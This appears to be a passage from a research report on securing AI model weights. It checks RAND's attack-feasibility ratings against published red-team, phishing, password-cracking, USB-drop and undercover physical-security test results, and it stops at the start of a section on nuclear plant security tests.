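The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives a bank up to six months to prepare for a test. The bank forms a control team, the small group of employees who know about the test, and lists its critical functions, the activities whose disruption would seriously harm its finances or services. There are usually ten at most. For each system that supports these functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers such as reading confidential data.

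An outside intelligence firm then spends about four to six weeks on a threat report. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed systems and revealing posts by employees, and works out which attackers are likely to target the bank. The bank gives the firm a technical overview of its systems, since a real attacker might have spent months gathering this information. The bank then selects at least three attack scenarios from the firm's proposals. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. Only the confidentiality scenario resembles the theft of model weights.

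The red team plans for two or three weeks and attacks for at least 12. The bank's security staff don't know about the test. The testers may use any part of the bank's network as a route to the flags, and may deceive staff or, with the bank's consent, try to enter its buildings. Their contract should forbid bribery, threats and blackmail. If a defender conclusively detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, attackers and defenders work through the rest of a scenario together.

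After the attack, the control team tells the defenders about the test and both sides write reports. Within ten weeks they replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. The bank then writes a summary and a repair plan, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules. The bank does not pass or fail. The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, considers a test successful if those involved performed it correctly, so a test can be successful even if the attackers made no progress.

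### What a leg-up does to the result

Under the framework, the control team may give the testers a leg-up if they run out of time or if the bank "has been successful in protecting itself". Without the help, the bank would learn nothing about its inner defences in either case. But the two cases are very different as evidence about feasibility, because running out of time doesn't show that a defence worked.

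*Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, an article by the security firm mnemonic, describes several leg-ups from one recent test. In one scenario, the testers imitated attackers who usually break in through a particular kind of web server. They spent weeks on the few such servers the bank had exposed to the internet and found no usable flaw. The control team gave them some information about the servers, but that didn't help. The control team then installed a back door on a server, which the testers used to complete the whole scenario.

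The team anticipated the objection that the leg-up is cheating. It replied that the test is meant to teach the organisation as much as possible, and that real attackers of this calibre do break into web servers. It estimated that such attackers have between six months and two years, while a red team has four to six weeks per scenario. This is a reasonable way to design a test. But the leg-up rests on a judgement that a real attacker would have got in, which is what a rating for initial access is supposed to estimate, so the completed scenario is evidence only about the steps after entry.

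Other leg-ups distort the result much less. The same team controlled a server and was waiting for a particular administrator to log in to it. The control team had another administrator with the same permissions log in instead. This saved the testers time but didn't let them skip any defence, since they still had to steal the credentials themselves. In another case, the control team told the testers where a target system was, and the testers later concluded that they could have found most of this information on their own.

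Suppose testers reach their flags in all ten tests, but in six of them the control team had to let them into the network. Counting all ten as successes would put the true success rate above 74 percent and rule out RAND scores of 1 to 3. But only four teams got in unaided, and four successes in ten are compatible with any score from 1 to 4.

The unaided rate is probably lower than an OC3 attacker's success rate would be, because that attacker has several months and is free to try other routes. The team in the web-server case decided against starting again with a different approach, but an attacker who only wanted to get in would have had no reason to stop. The OC3 rate therefore probably lies between the unaided and aided rates.

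Leg-ups can also affect the results for a single method. For example, mnemonic suggests that if too few employees click on a phishing link, a member of the control team might click on it instead, because testers can't ethically use the cruellest pretexts. Counting that click as a success would overstate how well the phishing worked, since the control team member clicked deliberately.

### Themes without breach rates

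The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments. The testers exploited unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, weak passwords, overly broad permissions and poor separation between parts of a network. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and on open file shares, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks, which would matter a great deal to an AI developer protecting its weights.

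The Bank publishes these themes but not how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, or how many kept the testers from their objectives. The only total it gives is 469 "successful tactics", about 36 per assessment, and it does not give the number of attempts. The ATT&CK catalogue has 14 tactics, so counting each one once per assessment would give at most 182. The Bank must therefore have counted repeated uses or individual techniques. The total also appears to combine attacks by outsiders and insiders, since malicious insiders were among the most common scenarios. Testers who play an insider presumably start with an employee's access.

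Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, reported in 2026 that security at the firms it tests is persistently high, especially in systems exposed to the internet, but not always as high behind the perimeter, where attackers may be able to expand their access. Firms had invested heavily in security products but had not always adapted them to their own systems, which weakened detection and could create a false sense of security. The Pentagon's test office described the same contrast between perimeter and interior in fiscal 2023. Norges Bank gave no counts, however, so "persistently high" could mean that the perimeter stops half of the testing teams or nearly all of them.

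Denmark began its tests in January 2019, but Danmarks Nationalbank's *FSOR 2025* (2026) does not give their number or outcomes. It describes the resilience of key financial firms as generally high, based on a survey in which the firms rated themselves and nobody verified the answers. The Deutsche Bundesbank refers to "a number of tests" since 2020.

EU authorities probably have the missing figures, because the European Central Bank's framework requires each red team to report which flags it reached, which attack paths failed and which leg-ups it received. An anonymous count of the firms that testers entered without a leg-up would allow a rough comparison with RAND's ratings.

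### Commercial testers' breach rates

The longest series of commercial figures here comes from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that sells penetration tests and so has an interest in showing that clients need them. Its customers include banks, energy companies, manufacturers, IT firms and government bodies. Its own reports cover tests in 2018, 2021–2022 and 2023. TechRadar's *Hackers can penetrate local networks in just 30 minutes* and BetaNews' *Cybercriminals can penetrate 93 percent of company networks* (2021) published two other sets of results.

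| Tests | Organisations whose internal network testers could enter | Time to get in | Route or skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 92% | Not given | One step was enough at half of the companies, usually through a flaw in a web application |
| Reported by TechRadar | 93% | 30 minutes at the fastest | Up to 13 routes into one company |
| Reported by BetaNews in 2021 | 93% | Two days on average | Compromised credentials at 71% of companies |
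| 2021–2022 | 96% | Five days and four hours on average | Full control of the infrastructure |
| 2023 | 96% | One day at the fastest | A low-skilled attacker was enough at 63% of organisations |

The samples appear to be small. Positive Technologies says its 2021–2022 sample was dozens of Russian companies. In the 2023 results, 4 percent of organisations kept the testers out. If that was a single organisation, the sample size was between 23 and 28. Even so, 22 breaches in 23 tests would put the true breach rate for such clients above about 81 percent. The small sample therefore matters less than the fact that the clients were not chosen at random and that Positive Technologies decided what counted as a breach.

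Taken at face value, the breach rates roughly match RAND's ratings. The experts gave OC3 attackers a 4 both for exploiting already patched flaws and for using exposed credentials. If each of these routes works 70 percent of the time, independently of the other, at least one works 91 percent of the time. In 2018, Positive Technologies found an average of two routes into each system. Breach rates of 92 or 96 percent therefore don't justify raising either score.

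The 63 percent figure for skill, which the trade publication EC MEA reported, is also compatible with the ratings, though it seems more alarming. For OC1 attackers, the experts gave a 3 to patched flaws, exposed credentials and social engineering. An amateur with two independent routes that each work 40 percent of the time would get in 64 percent of the time. The figure is also based on professionals' estimates of how much skill an attack would have needed, which are weaker evidence than attacks by real amateurs. When Holm and Sommestad simulated novices with ready-made tools, the novices rarely succeeded.

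Only the 71 percent for compromised credentials can be compared with RAND's rating of a particular method. BetaNews attributes that figure mainly to simple passwords, and RAND's experts gave password guessing and cracking only a 3 for OC3 attackers, or at most 60 percent. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the score is too low, because the experts' average company has multifactor authentication, which should stop an outsider who has only a password. Many of these clients were probably below SL1 in this respect.

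Picus Security (2025), which sells software that simulates attacks, reports in the headline of its press release that 46 percent of enterprise passwords are vulnerable to cracking, twice the share in 2024. As with the jump in CISA's figures for valid accounts, the increase may partly reflect a change in the sample or the method.

Positive Technologies also reports what happened after entry. In 2023, its testers could have taken full control at every company where they ran an internal test. In 2021–2022, they triggered 89 percent of the events that clients had named as critical to their business. Triggering such an event is closer to completing a theft than breaching the perimeter is, but the figure is a share of events, not of companies, so a few clients that named many events could have dominated it.

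These figures are also dated. The latest are from 2023, before AI tools made hacking skills widely available. If the clients' defences have not improved since then, the same attacks should now require less expertise.

### Whether banks are harder to breach

Large regulated banks are probably harder to break into from outside than a typical client of Positive Technologies. The best evidence is Norges Bank's description of the banks' internet-facing systems and the weeks that mnemonic's team spent attacking web servers without success. But the banks that supervisors chose for testing were already strong. *When will my entity learn the most from a TIBER test*, by De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank (2023), advises firms to have basic security measures in place before a test. Any advantage these banks have may therefore come from their budgets and ordinary supervision rather than from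 the tests.

The published data can't show how large the difference is, because Positive Technologies' overall rates combine financial firms with its other clients and the supervisors give no comparable rate. The Pentagon's test office found that military commands almost always do better in later assessments, but the supervisors' reports don't compare banks' earlier and later results, so the effect of repeated testing on banks is also uncertain.

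The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) said its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices, and many of the weaknesses in the 2025 edition are basic too. The Bank may have tested different firms in different years, so the repeated findings don't show that banks ignore their test results. The Bank also urges firms to hire a different testing company each time, which brings in new methods but makes a bank's successive results harder to compare.

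The EU's testing requirement could produce better evidence because the largest banks can no longer opt out. But *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (Richter and Wellischowitsch, 2025) warns that compulsory tests could become a formality. A bank that only wants its certificate has little reason to hire the most capable attackers, so its results could improve even if its security did not.

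## Trials of a single attack method with counted attempts

Bank tests and red-team operations combine many methods, so their results rarely show how well any single method works. Some researchers and government auditors have tried one method hundreds or thousands of times and counted the successes. These trials are the closest in form to RAND's ratings, which also give probabilities for one attack vector at a time. But the trials count individual passwords, emails or devices, whereas RAND's experts rated whole operations, each of which may involve hundreds of emails.

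### Password cracking at the Interior Department

In June 2023, the US Interior Department's Office of Inspector General (2023) told a congressional subcommittee that its inspectors had cracked 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active user passwords, or 21 percent. These included the passwords of 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 accounts of senior government employees. According to the inspection report, the equipment cost less than $15,000, and the inspectors cracked 16 percent of the passwords in the first 90 minutes.

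A cracking program hashes guesses until one matches a stored hash. It runs on the attacker's own machine, so a limit on failed logins doesn't slow it down. The equipment costs more than an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget, but only a small part of an OC3 attacker's. An OC2 attacker could still do most of the same work, because a machine a tenth as fast would get through the first 90 minutes of guesses in 15 hours.

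RAND's modest scores for password cracking (2 for OC2 attackers and 3 for OC3) also cover obtaining the hashes. An organisation normally keeps its full set of hashes in its central account system, and anyone who can copy that set has usually compromised the domain already. At an earlier stage, an intruder might find only a few hashes. If each had a 21 percent chance of being crackable, ten would yield at least one password 91 percent of the time.

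That chance varies a lot between kinds of account, though. CISA's red teams cracked none of 725 service-account passwords at two organisations, a result that would be practically impossible if those passwords were as easy to crack as the Interior Department's. The Interior test is therefore good evidence that cracking ordinary employees' passwords is cheap, but little reason to raise the ratings for outsiders.

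### Phishing in two large workforces

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, report a 15-month trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Staff clicked on 5.67 percent of the 117,864 emails, and for 4.14 percent they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached file. A quarter of them did so at least once.

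The company randomly varied whether the emails carried a warning that they looked suspicious. Staff who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a detailed one. The rates per email were about 7.6, 2.5 and 2.3 percent. The company had not put these warnings on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. The warnings might work less well in ordinary use.

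The company also sent half the staff to a training page whenever they fell for an email. This group took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the untrained group. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so Lain and colleagues suggest false confidence as one explanation.

A second trial found a small benefit from training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly phishing campaigns in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Each month, the 19,789 employees each received one of ten messages. Four groups received different kinds of training after a click, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half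 of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

The wording of the message mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7 percent of staff clicked, and by the eighth 56 percent had clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep trying different messages will probably fool somebody, even if the staff have had this sort of training.

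Neither trial fully reproduces a real attack. UC San Diego Health set its email system to let the simulated messages through, so the results don't account for the filters a real attacker would have to get past. But the emails in the earlier trial imitated mass campaigns, and messages written for a particular person are usually more convincing. AI has since made such tailoring easier. Lain and colleagues were also unsure whether their results apply to companies with very specialised IT workers, such as software firms, and AI developers employ many such workers.

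An OC1 attacker can easily send a few hundred emails. Getting them past a good filter and setting up a convincing fake login page takes more skill, which may be why the experts' score for social engineering rises from 3 for OC1 to 4 for OC2 and 5 for OC3.

### USB drives on a university campus

In April 2015, eight students left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois for an experiment that Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues describe in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. There were five kinds of drive: some had keys attached, some had a return address, some were marked "confidential", some were marked as containing exam solutions, and the controls had no label. The files on the drives were web pages that contacted the researchers' server when opened but ran no code on the person's computer.

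People opened files on 135 drives, or 45 percent, the first within six minutes and half of them within about seven hours. The tempting labels made no significant difference. People opened files on 29 percent of the drives with a return address, compared with 45 percent of the unlabelled ones, probably because finders could write to the owner, but that difference could be chance.

Tischer and colleagues put the attack's success rate between 45 and 98 percent. The upper figure counts every drive that disappeared, since somebody might have plugged one in without opening a file. But people returned 36 drives that, according to the researchers, nobody had connected, and excluding those lowers the upper figure to about 86 percent. Two earlier informal studies found lower rates for opened files, 37 and 17 percent, so the campus may have been an unusually easy place for this attack.

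An amateur could afford to leave ten drives in a car park, and if each had a 45 percent chance of having a file opened, at least one almost certainly would. RAND's experts still gave planting portable devices only a 2 for OC1 and OC2 attackers. The two results are compatible because an attacker who wants model weights needs an employee to use a drive on a company computer that accepts it. Many of the drives in the trial probably ended up in personal laptops, since 54 of the 62 people who answered the survey on the drives were students and only seven were staff. The attacker's code must also run on the company computer, and Windows no longer runs programs from a USB drive automatically. Getting around this requires more skill than copying a file onto a drive.

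### The arithmetic of many targets

If 2 percent of recipients fall for a message, the chance that one recipient doesn't is 0.98. For 100 independent recipients, the chance that nobody falls for it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. The attacker therefore fools at least one person 87 percent of the time. The same calculation for the rates in these trials gives:

| What counts as a success | Rate per attempt | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 |
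|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Dangerous action after an email with no warning | 7.6% | 55% | Over 99% |
| Dangerous action after an email with a detailed warning | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Click on the least effective message at UC San Diego Health | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| Click on the most effective message there | 30.8% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Password cracked at the Interior Department | 21% | 91% | Over 99% |
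| File opened on a dropped USB drive | 45% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The detailed warnings cut the number of dangerous actions by 70 percent, a large effect for the average employee. But if an attacker emails 100 people, the warnings reduce the chance of at least one success only from near certainty to 90 percent. They help more if the attacker emails ten.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that each recipient is fooled independently of the others. All the recipients of a campaign get a similar message through the same filter, so they tend to be safe or exposed together. Suppose a filter stops half of all campaigns completely, and the other half fool 4 percent of recipients. The average rate is still 2 percent, but an attacker who sends 100 messages in one campaign has only a 49 percent chance of fooling anyone.

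Recipients can also protect each other by reporting an email. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimate that 8 to 25 people would report a campaign that targeted 100, and that the first report would probably come within five minutes. Defenders could then delete the message before most people have read it. But warnings don't always stop an attack. On the second day of the USB experiment, students discussed the drives on Facebook and Reddit, and two people advised others not to plug them in. The drives left that day still worked about as often as the first day's, apart from those with return addresses.

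### From a click or a password to access

A click means only that somebody opened a web page. In the earlier phishing trial, 73 percent of the emails that staff clicked on led to a dangerous action. That share is somewhat too high because the company could not detect people who opened an attachment without enabling macros. The company also didn't check whether the passwords people entered were real.

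The share was far lower when the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) tested a large hospital. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, reports that the testers sent 2,171 phishing emails and the hospital blocked only the last 500. Of the people who received the rest, 108 clicked and one entered a password. That is one password from 1,671 delivered emails, and at that rate 100 emails would have a 6 percent chance of capturing a password. The journal also reports that no employee at another hospital, in the north-east, responded to the simulated phishing.

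However, HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* reports that one captured login was enough to get the testers into an account management application, which did not require a second factor. By contrast, CISA's testers could not use the twelve passwords they captured at a healthcare organisation, partly because its cloud accounts required a second factor. The number of people an attacker fools may therefore matter less than what each stolen password gives access to.

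The type of second factor also matters. A fake login page can ask for a code from a text message or an app and pass it to the real site before it expires. A hardware security key prevents this because its response is valid only for the genuine site's address. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money would probably get more from technical measures than from training, and they mention hardware keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

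If every account required a strong second factor, most of the passwords in these trials would not be enough for an outsider to log in. But a second factor doesn't stop an employee from running a malicious file, and an attacker who controls the employee's computer can use a session the employee has already opened. Second factors also protect only the systems that require them. The Interior Department's inspectors listed the lack of multifactor authentication among the department's failures, along with its easily cracked passwords.

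Even a working login may belong to someone who cannot reach the weights. Suppose 20 of an AI developer's 1,000 employees have access to them, and a message to the whole company fools 2 percent of recipients. The attacker can expect about 20 victims, but the chance that at least one of them has access is 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). Otherwise, the attacker still has to move from an ordinary account to a more useful one. RAND's experts counted a step as a success only if it directly advanced the theft, so many of the successes in these trials would not count on their scale.

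### Inspectors' estimates of the skill an attacker needs

HHS OIG also estimates how skilled an attacker would have to be, which few other testers do in public. This was a stated objective when it tested eight divisions of the health department in fiscal 2016 and 2017, and again when it and a contractor tested ten state and territorial systems for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, between 2020 and 2022.

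HHS OIG's *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* (2025) concludes that an attacker would likely need a "moderate to significant" level of sophistication to compromise the ten systems. Their defences were generally effective against unsophisticated or limited attacks, but the testers found 53 instances of weak controls, most often in encrypting data in transit and fixing known software flaws. In earlier tests, from 2010 to 2012, the office found that most of the states it examined lacked adequate protection.

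The individual results suggest caution about these labels. HHS OIG's *Alabama MMIS and E&E System Security Controls Were Adequate* (2024) reports that none of the simulated attacks compromised Alabama's system, but estimates that an attacker would need only a "moderate" level of sophistication to compromise it. For Utah, HHS OIG put the level at "significant", which it defined as expertise from advanced training and the persistence to get around most of the defences. A successful break-in is evidence that the team's own skill was sufficient, but after a failure like the one in Alabama, the label is a judgement about what a better or more patient attacker could do.

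The labels don't include a budget or team size, so they match RAND's classes only loosely. "Significant" sounds like the experienced professionals of OC3, and "moderate" could describe a capable OC2 attacker. If so, the estimates fit the experts' view that amateurs usually have a much harder time than professionals. They fit less well with the experts' score of 3 for amateurs exploiting already patched flaws, but state Medicaid systems have to meet federal security requirements and may be better protected than RAND's average company. The summary omits how many of the ten systems the testers compromised, which would have been more useful than the label.

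## Undercover tests of guarded buildings and checkpoints

US government investigators have also tested guards in person, trying hundreds of times to get themselves or a forbidden object past them. In most series of tests, they succeeded about half the time or more. These results don't necessarily contradict RAND's table, which gives evading physical access controls a score of 1 for every attacker below the level of a state. A thief who wants model weights must get past the guard and then reach a locked server room or a computer with access to the weights, and none of the published counts covers that second step.

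### False police credentials in 2000

In April and May 2000, GAO agents carrying fake badges and credentials tried to enter 19 federal sites and two commercial airports in the Washington area and Orlando, Florida, by claiming to be armed law enforcement officers. GAO's *Responses of Federal Agencies and Airports We Surveyed About Access Security Improvements* (2001) reports that they got into all 21 without passing through a metal detector or X-ray screening, and that nobody challenged their credentials.

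*Intelligence* (Cole, 2000), a short news item on the test, reports that the sites included CIA headquarters and the Pentagon. The agents had bought the badges from catalogues and printed the identity cards on an ink-jet printer, and the cards looked nothing like real ones. The agents got into 18 sites on the first try and the other three on the second. At 15 sites they reached the area outside the office suite of the top official, often a cabinet secretary. News On 6, a local broadcaster, reports that the agents worked in twos and threes and that nobody searched their briefcases. At the airports they also obtained boarding passes and permits to carry firearms on board.

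Badges bought from a catalogue and cards printed at home would probably fit within an amateur's $1,000 budget. If getting into the building were enough, 21 successes out of 21 would put the true success rate above 87 percent and rule out a RAND score of 1. But the cover story relied on the sites' habit of letting armed officers skip screening, and GAO's agents were professional investigators who could presumably pass as officers. A criminal who did the same at FBI headquarters would risk prison, and RAND's score accounts for whether an attacker would accept that risk.

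The result is also old, and 37 of the 43 agencies and airports that GAO surveyed in 2001 reported specific changes in response. Many said they required officers who were not on official business to hand over their weapons and go through screening like other visitors, and some said they escorted all visiting officers. GAO did not check whether the agencies had made these changes.

### Forbidden items and contract guards

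The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees about 13,000 contract guards at federal buildings. In 2009, GAO investigators hid bomb components costing less than $150 on their bodies and walked past these guards at ten high-security buildings in four cities. The guards missed the components every time. According to Government Executive's *Protective service blasted for security gaps at federal buildings* (2009), the investigators then assembled the device inside and carried it in a briefcase into several government offices.

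GAO (2009) told a Senate committee that FPS responded by testing its guards more often. In 53 of these tests, the guards identified the prohibited items 18 times, or 34 percent.

GAO tested guards again in early 2024, reporting preliminary results that July (GAO 2024) and final results in *Federal Protective Service* (GAO 2025). In 27 tests at 14 buildings, 11 of them high-risk, investigators carried in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards missed the item in 13 of the tests. FPS had run 529 tests of its own in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. GAO excluded 41 with unusable records, and guards missed about half of the items in the remaining 488. GAO's 27 tests are too few to give a precise miss rate, particularly since some took place at the same building, but the larger FPS series supports their result.

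Detection rose from none of ten to about half, but the guards may not have improved. The 2009 investigators hid separate components on their bodies, whereas those in 2024 carried a complete object in a bag. FPS's own tests also varied by region until it introduced a standard test kit in 2022.

FPS's records don't explain the failures well either. They list "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 percent of cases, including some where the written account points to faulty equipment or a badly conducted search. During the same four years, the guards detected more than 750,000 prohibited items from real visitors. This is weak evidence that the screening works, because nobody knows how many items the guards missed, and most of the visitors were probably not trying to hide anything.

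In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require FPS to standardise how it collects and analyses test results (Government Executive, 2025). GAO had made similar recommendations, which it still listed as open after FPS gave an update in May 2026.

These tests measured whether guards find a prohibited object, not whether they keep an intruder out. Many of these buildings are open to the public, so the investigators could have walked in without the knife. Someone stealing model weights would be more likely to carry a laptop or a storage drive, which guards looking for weapons have no reason to stop. The results would be more relevant to an AI developer that relied on bag searches to keep storage devices out of its server rooms, since guards who miss half of the batons and knives will probably miss many drives too.

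### Airport checkpoints

Airport screeners have missed a larger share of test items than the contract guards did in 2024, but the official results are classified and the numbers come from leaks. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. After a metal detector sounded in one test, a screener patted the tester down but missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

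With 67 successes in 70 attempts, the true success rate for such tests is above about 89 percent. ABC reported failures at dozens of airports, but Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, put the number at eight in his congressional testimony, *TSA* (2015). He could not state the failure rate in public, but he said the results were consistent at every airport and blamed technology, procedures and human error. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, he told another hearing that the results didn't surprise TSA because its internal tests had shown much the same.

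Within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a plan to correct the deficiencies. TSA opened a training academy for screeners and changed its procedures. It also ended one form of a practice that let randomly chosen passengers use the faster lanes without a risk assessment.

The DHS inspector general's office tested TSA checkpoints again in 2017. Its unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), mentions vulnerabilities in screeners' performance and in equipment but gives no failure rate. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the rate was 80 percent and were told that this was "in the ballpark". CBS News put it at more than 70 percent, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal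 probe finds* (2017).

ABC's source called this an improvement on 2015. The number of tests in the later round is secret, but if it was also 70, a fall from 67 failures to 56 would be too large to explain by chance. The objects the testers carried are also secret, so the improvement may only reflect easier tests.

Very little has been made public since. In 2019 GAO examined TSA's own covert tests but left the results out of its public report. TSA had set up a process in 2015 for dealing with vulnerabilities across the agency, but according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*, the agency had not yet resolved any that testers had identified.

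The inspector general issued another classified report in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* says the report found that many body scanners could not properly check shoes, which passengers had been allowed to keep on since that July. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem. TSA had not formally replied by March 2026, and no newer failure rate appears to be public.

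### Whether the testers knew too much

In 2013 John Pistole, who then ran TSA, told Congress that the agency's testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were and could conceal items in ways that the best terrorists could not. Such knowledge could greatly raise the success rate, because a tester who knows what makes a screener search someone, or which objects a scanner tends to miss, can plan around it. An ordinary attacker has to guess and may get only one chance.

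Pistole was talking about TSA's earlier tests, and the argument fits the later ones less well. Roth said auditors "without any special knowledge or training" carried out the 2015 tests. A source quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* said the 2017 testers were secretaries and administrative workers. This answers only part of the objection, because someone else may have planned the tests, and Roth's office had been testing airports for years and knew what had worked before.

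After the 2015 leak, Homeland Security officials replied that airports have other layers of security, including dogs and measures that passengers don't see. That is a fair point about flight safety, since a failure at the checkpoint doesn't mean an attack would succeed. In 2017 TSA accepted the findings.

When testers have inside knowledge, their results are also a fairer guide to weight theft than to terrorism. RAND's OC3 class of attackers includes employees, who know their company's procedures, and criminal groups with several months to watch how people enter a building.

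Some testing arrangements make security look better than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a GAO finding that screeners at 40 airports did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than when local TSA staff had run them. In an earlier case, a message on TSA's internal network described undercover testers and their methods to staff. Defense Daily reported that a senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general, whose tests it had compromised. A low failure rate in an agency's own tests therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as a high failure rate in tests run by outsiders.

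### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

GAO's investigators work for Congress, but commercial testers depend on their client's permission, which other authorities may not accept. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. Just after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off the alarm. They showed the responding deputies a letter authorising the test. The county sheriff arrested them anyway, because he did not think the state could authorise a break-in at a county building.

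Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The court administration acknowledged that it had hired Coalfire but said it had not intended the work to include forced entry. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to settle for $600,000.

The operation tested entry and response at one building. The testers got in, and the alarm brought the deputies. The case matters more for its effect on other tests. A testing company that fears arrests has good reasons to work in daylight, avoid forcing doors and tell the police beforehand, which makes the test less like a burglary. If testers fail under those conditions, that is only weak evidence that a burglar would fail too.

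AI developers could face the same dispute over who can give permission. Many keep their weights in data centres that belong to other companies, and can't authorise a break-in there. Testers may therefore be allowed to test a developer's offices but not the building that holds the servers.

### How far the intruders got

The published tests differ in what they counted as success:

| Test | Successes | What success meant |
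|---|---|---|
| GAO, false credentials, 2000 | 21 of 21 | Entering the site without screening |
| GAO, bomb components, 2009 | 10 of 10 | Getting an object past guards |
| FPS, follow-up tests from July 2009 | 35 of 53 | Getting an object past guards |
| FPS, fiscal 2020 to 2023 | About half of 488 | Getting an object past guards |
| GAO, contract guards, 2024 | 13 of 27 | Getting an object past guards |
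| DHS inspector general, airports, 2015 | 67 of 70 | Getting an object past screeners |
| DHS inspector general, airports, 2017 | Reportedly 70 to 80 percent | Getting an object past screeners |
| GAO, veterans' medical facilities, 2025 | 30 of 30 | Bringing in a knife |
| GAO, some of the same facilities, 2025 | 8 of 16 | Entering rooms closed to the public |

Only the last row shows how often intruders got from a building's public area into a restricted one. In 2025 GAO investigators carried a knife into 30 medical facilities of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Staff did not detect it at any of them, though only two had metal detectors. One detector was not in use, and the other sounded but nobody questioned the investigator, as Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) also reports.

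At 16 of the facilities, investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public. GAO reports that at eight of these they got into places such as staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a lab for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five. At two others, staff questioned them, but only after they had got in. At the remaining facility, they apparently reached staff areas and found the other doors locked.

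Succeeding half the time would be a 3 on RAND's scale, but these rooms are poor stand-ins for a server room. The investigators tried doors as they saw opportunities, so they probably chose the easy ones. They do not seem to have tried to get through locked doors, as a determined thief would. VA policy requires access controls on computer and telecommunications closets, but GAO does not list any such closets among the rooms its investigators entered.

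The locked doors matter because each additional barrier reduces the chance of reaching the weights. If an intruder gets past the guards 90 percent of the time, from there into staff areas 50 percent of the time, and from there through the server room's door 20 percent of the time, the chance of doing all three is 9 percent. That is a 1 on RAND's scale, even though the guards almost always fail. If the intruder got through the last door half the time, the chance would be about 23 percent, which is a 2. Under RAND's rule for its benchmarks, a score of 2 for OC3 attackers would mean including defences against this vector starting at SL3 instead of SL4.

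The experts gave OC3 attackers a higher score, 3, for direct physical access to sensitive systems, probably because that class includes employees, whose own badges may open the door. Tests in which strangers talk their way past a guard provide little evidence about employees.

Some testers, including the Pentagon's close access teams, have tried to get past the guard's desk, but they have not published how often they succeeded. Roth's office reported in 2012 on tests in which auditors tried to enter the secure areas of airports. The auditors found that people without clearance could have had unaccompanied access to aircraft and checked baggage. Roth called the results "disappointing", but the success rate is classified.

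## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and undercover purchases of nuclear material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, specifies the attackers they must be able to defeat, whereas the guards at ordinary federal buildings had no particular attacker to prepare for. The NRC also has role-players attack every plant on a fixed schedule. The role-players now rarely win, but the NRC has decided to stop running these exercises itself and to stop scoring them.

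### The attacker a plant must be able to defeat

The NRC's specification, called the "design basis threat", covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, but the details are secret. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012) says the version that took effect in 2007 assumes attackers who are willing to kill and die, know which equipment to destroy, and may split into several teams.

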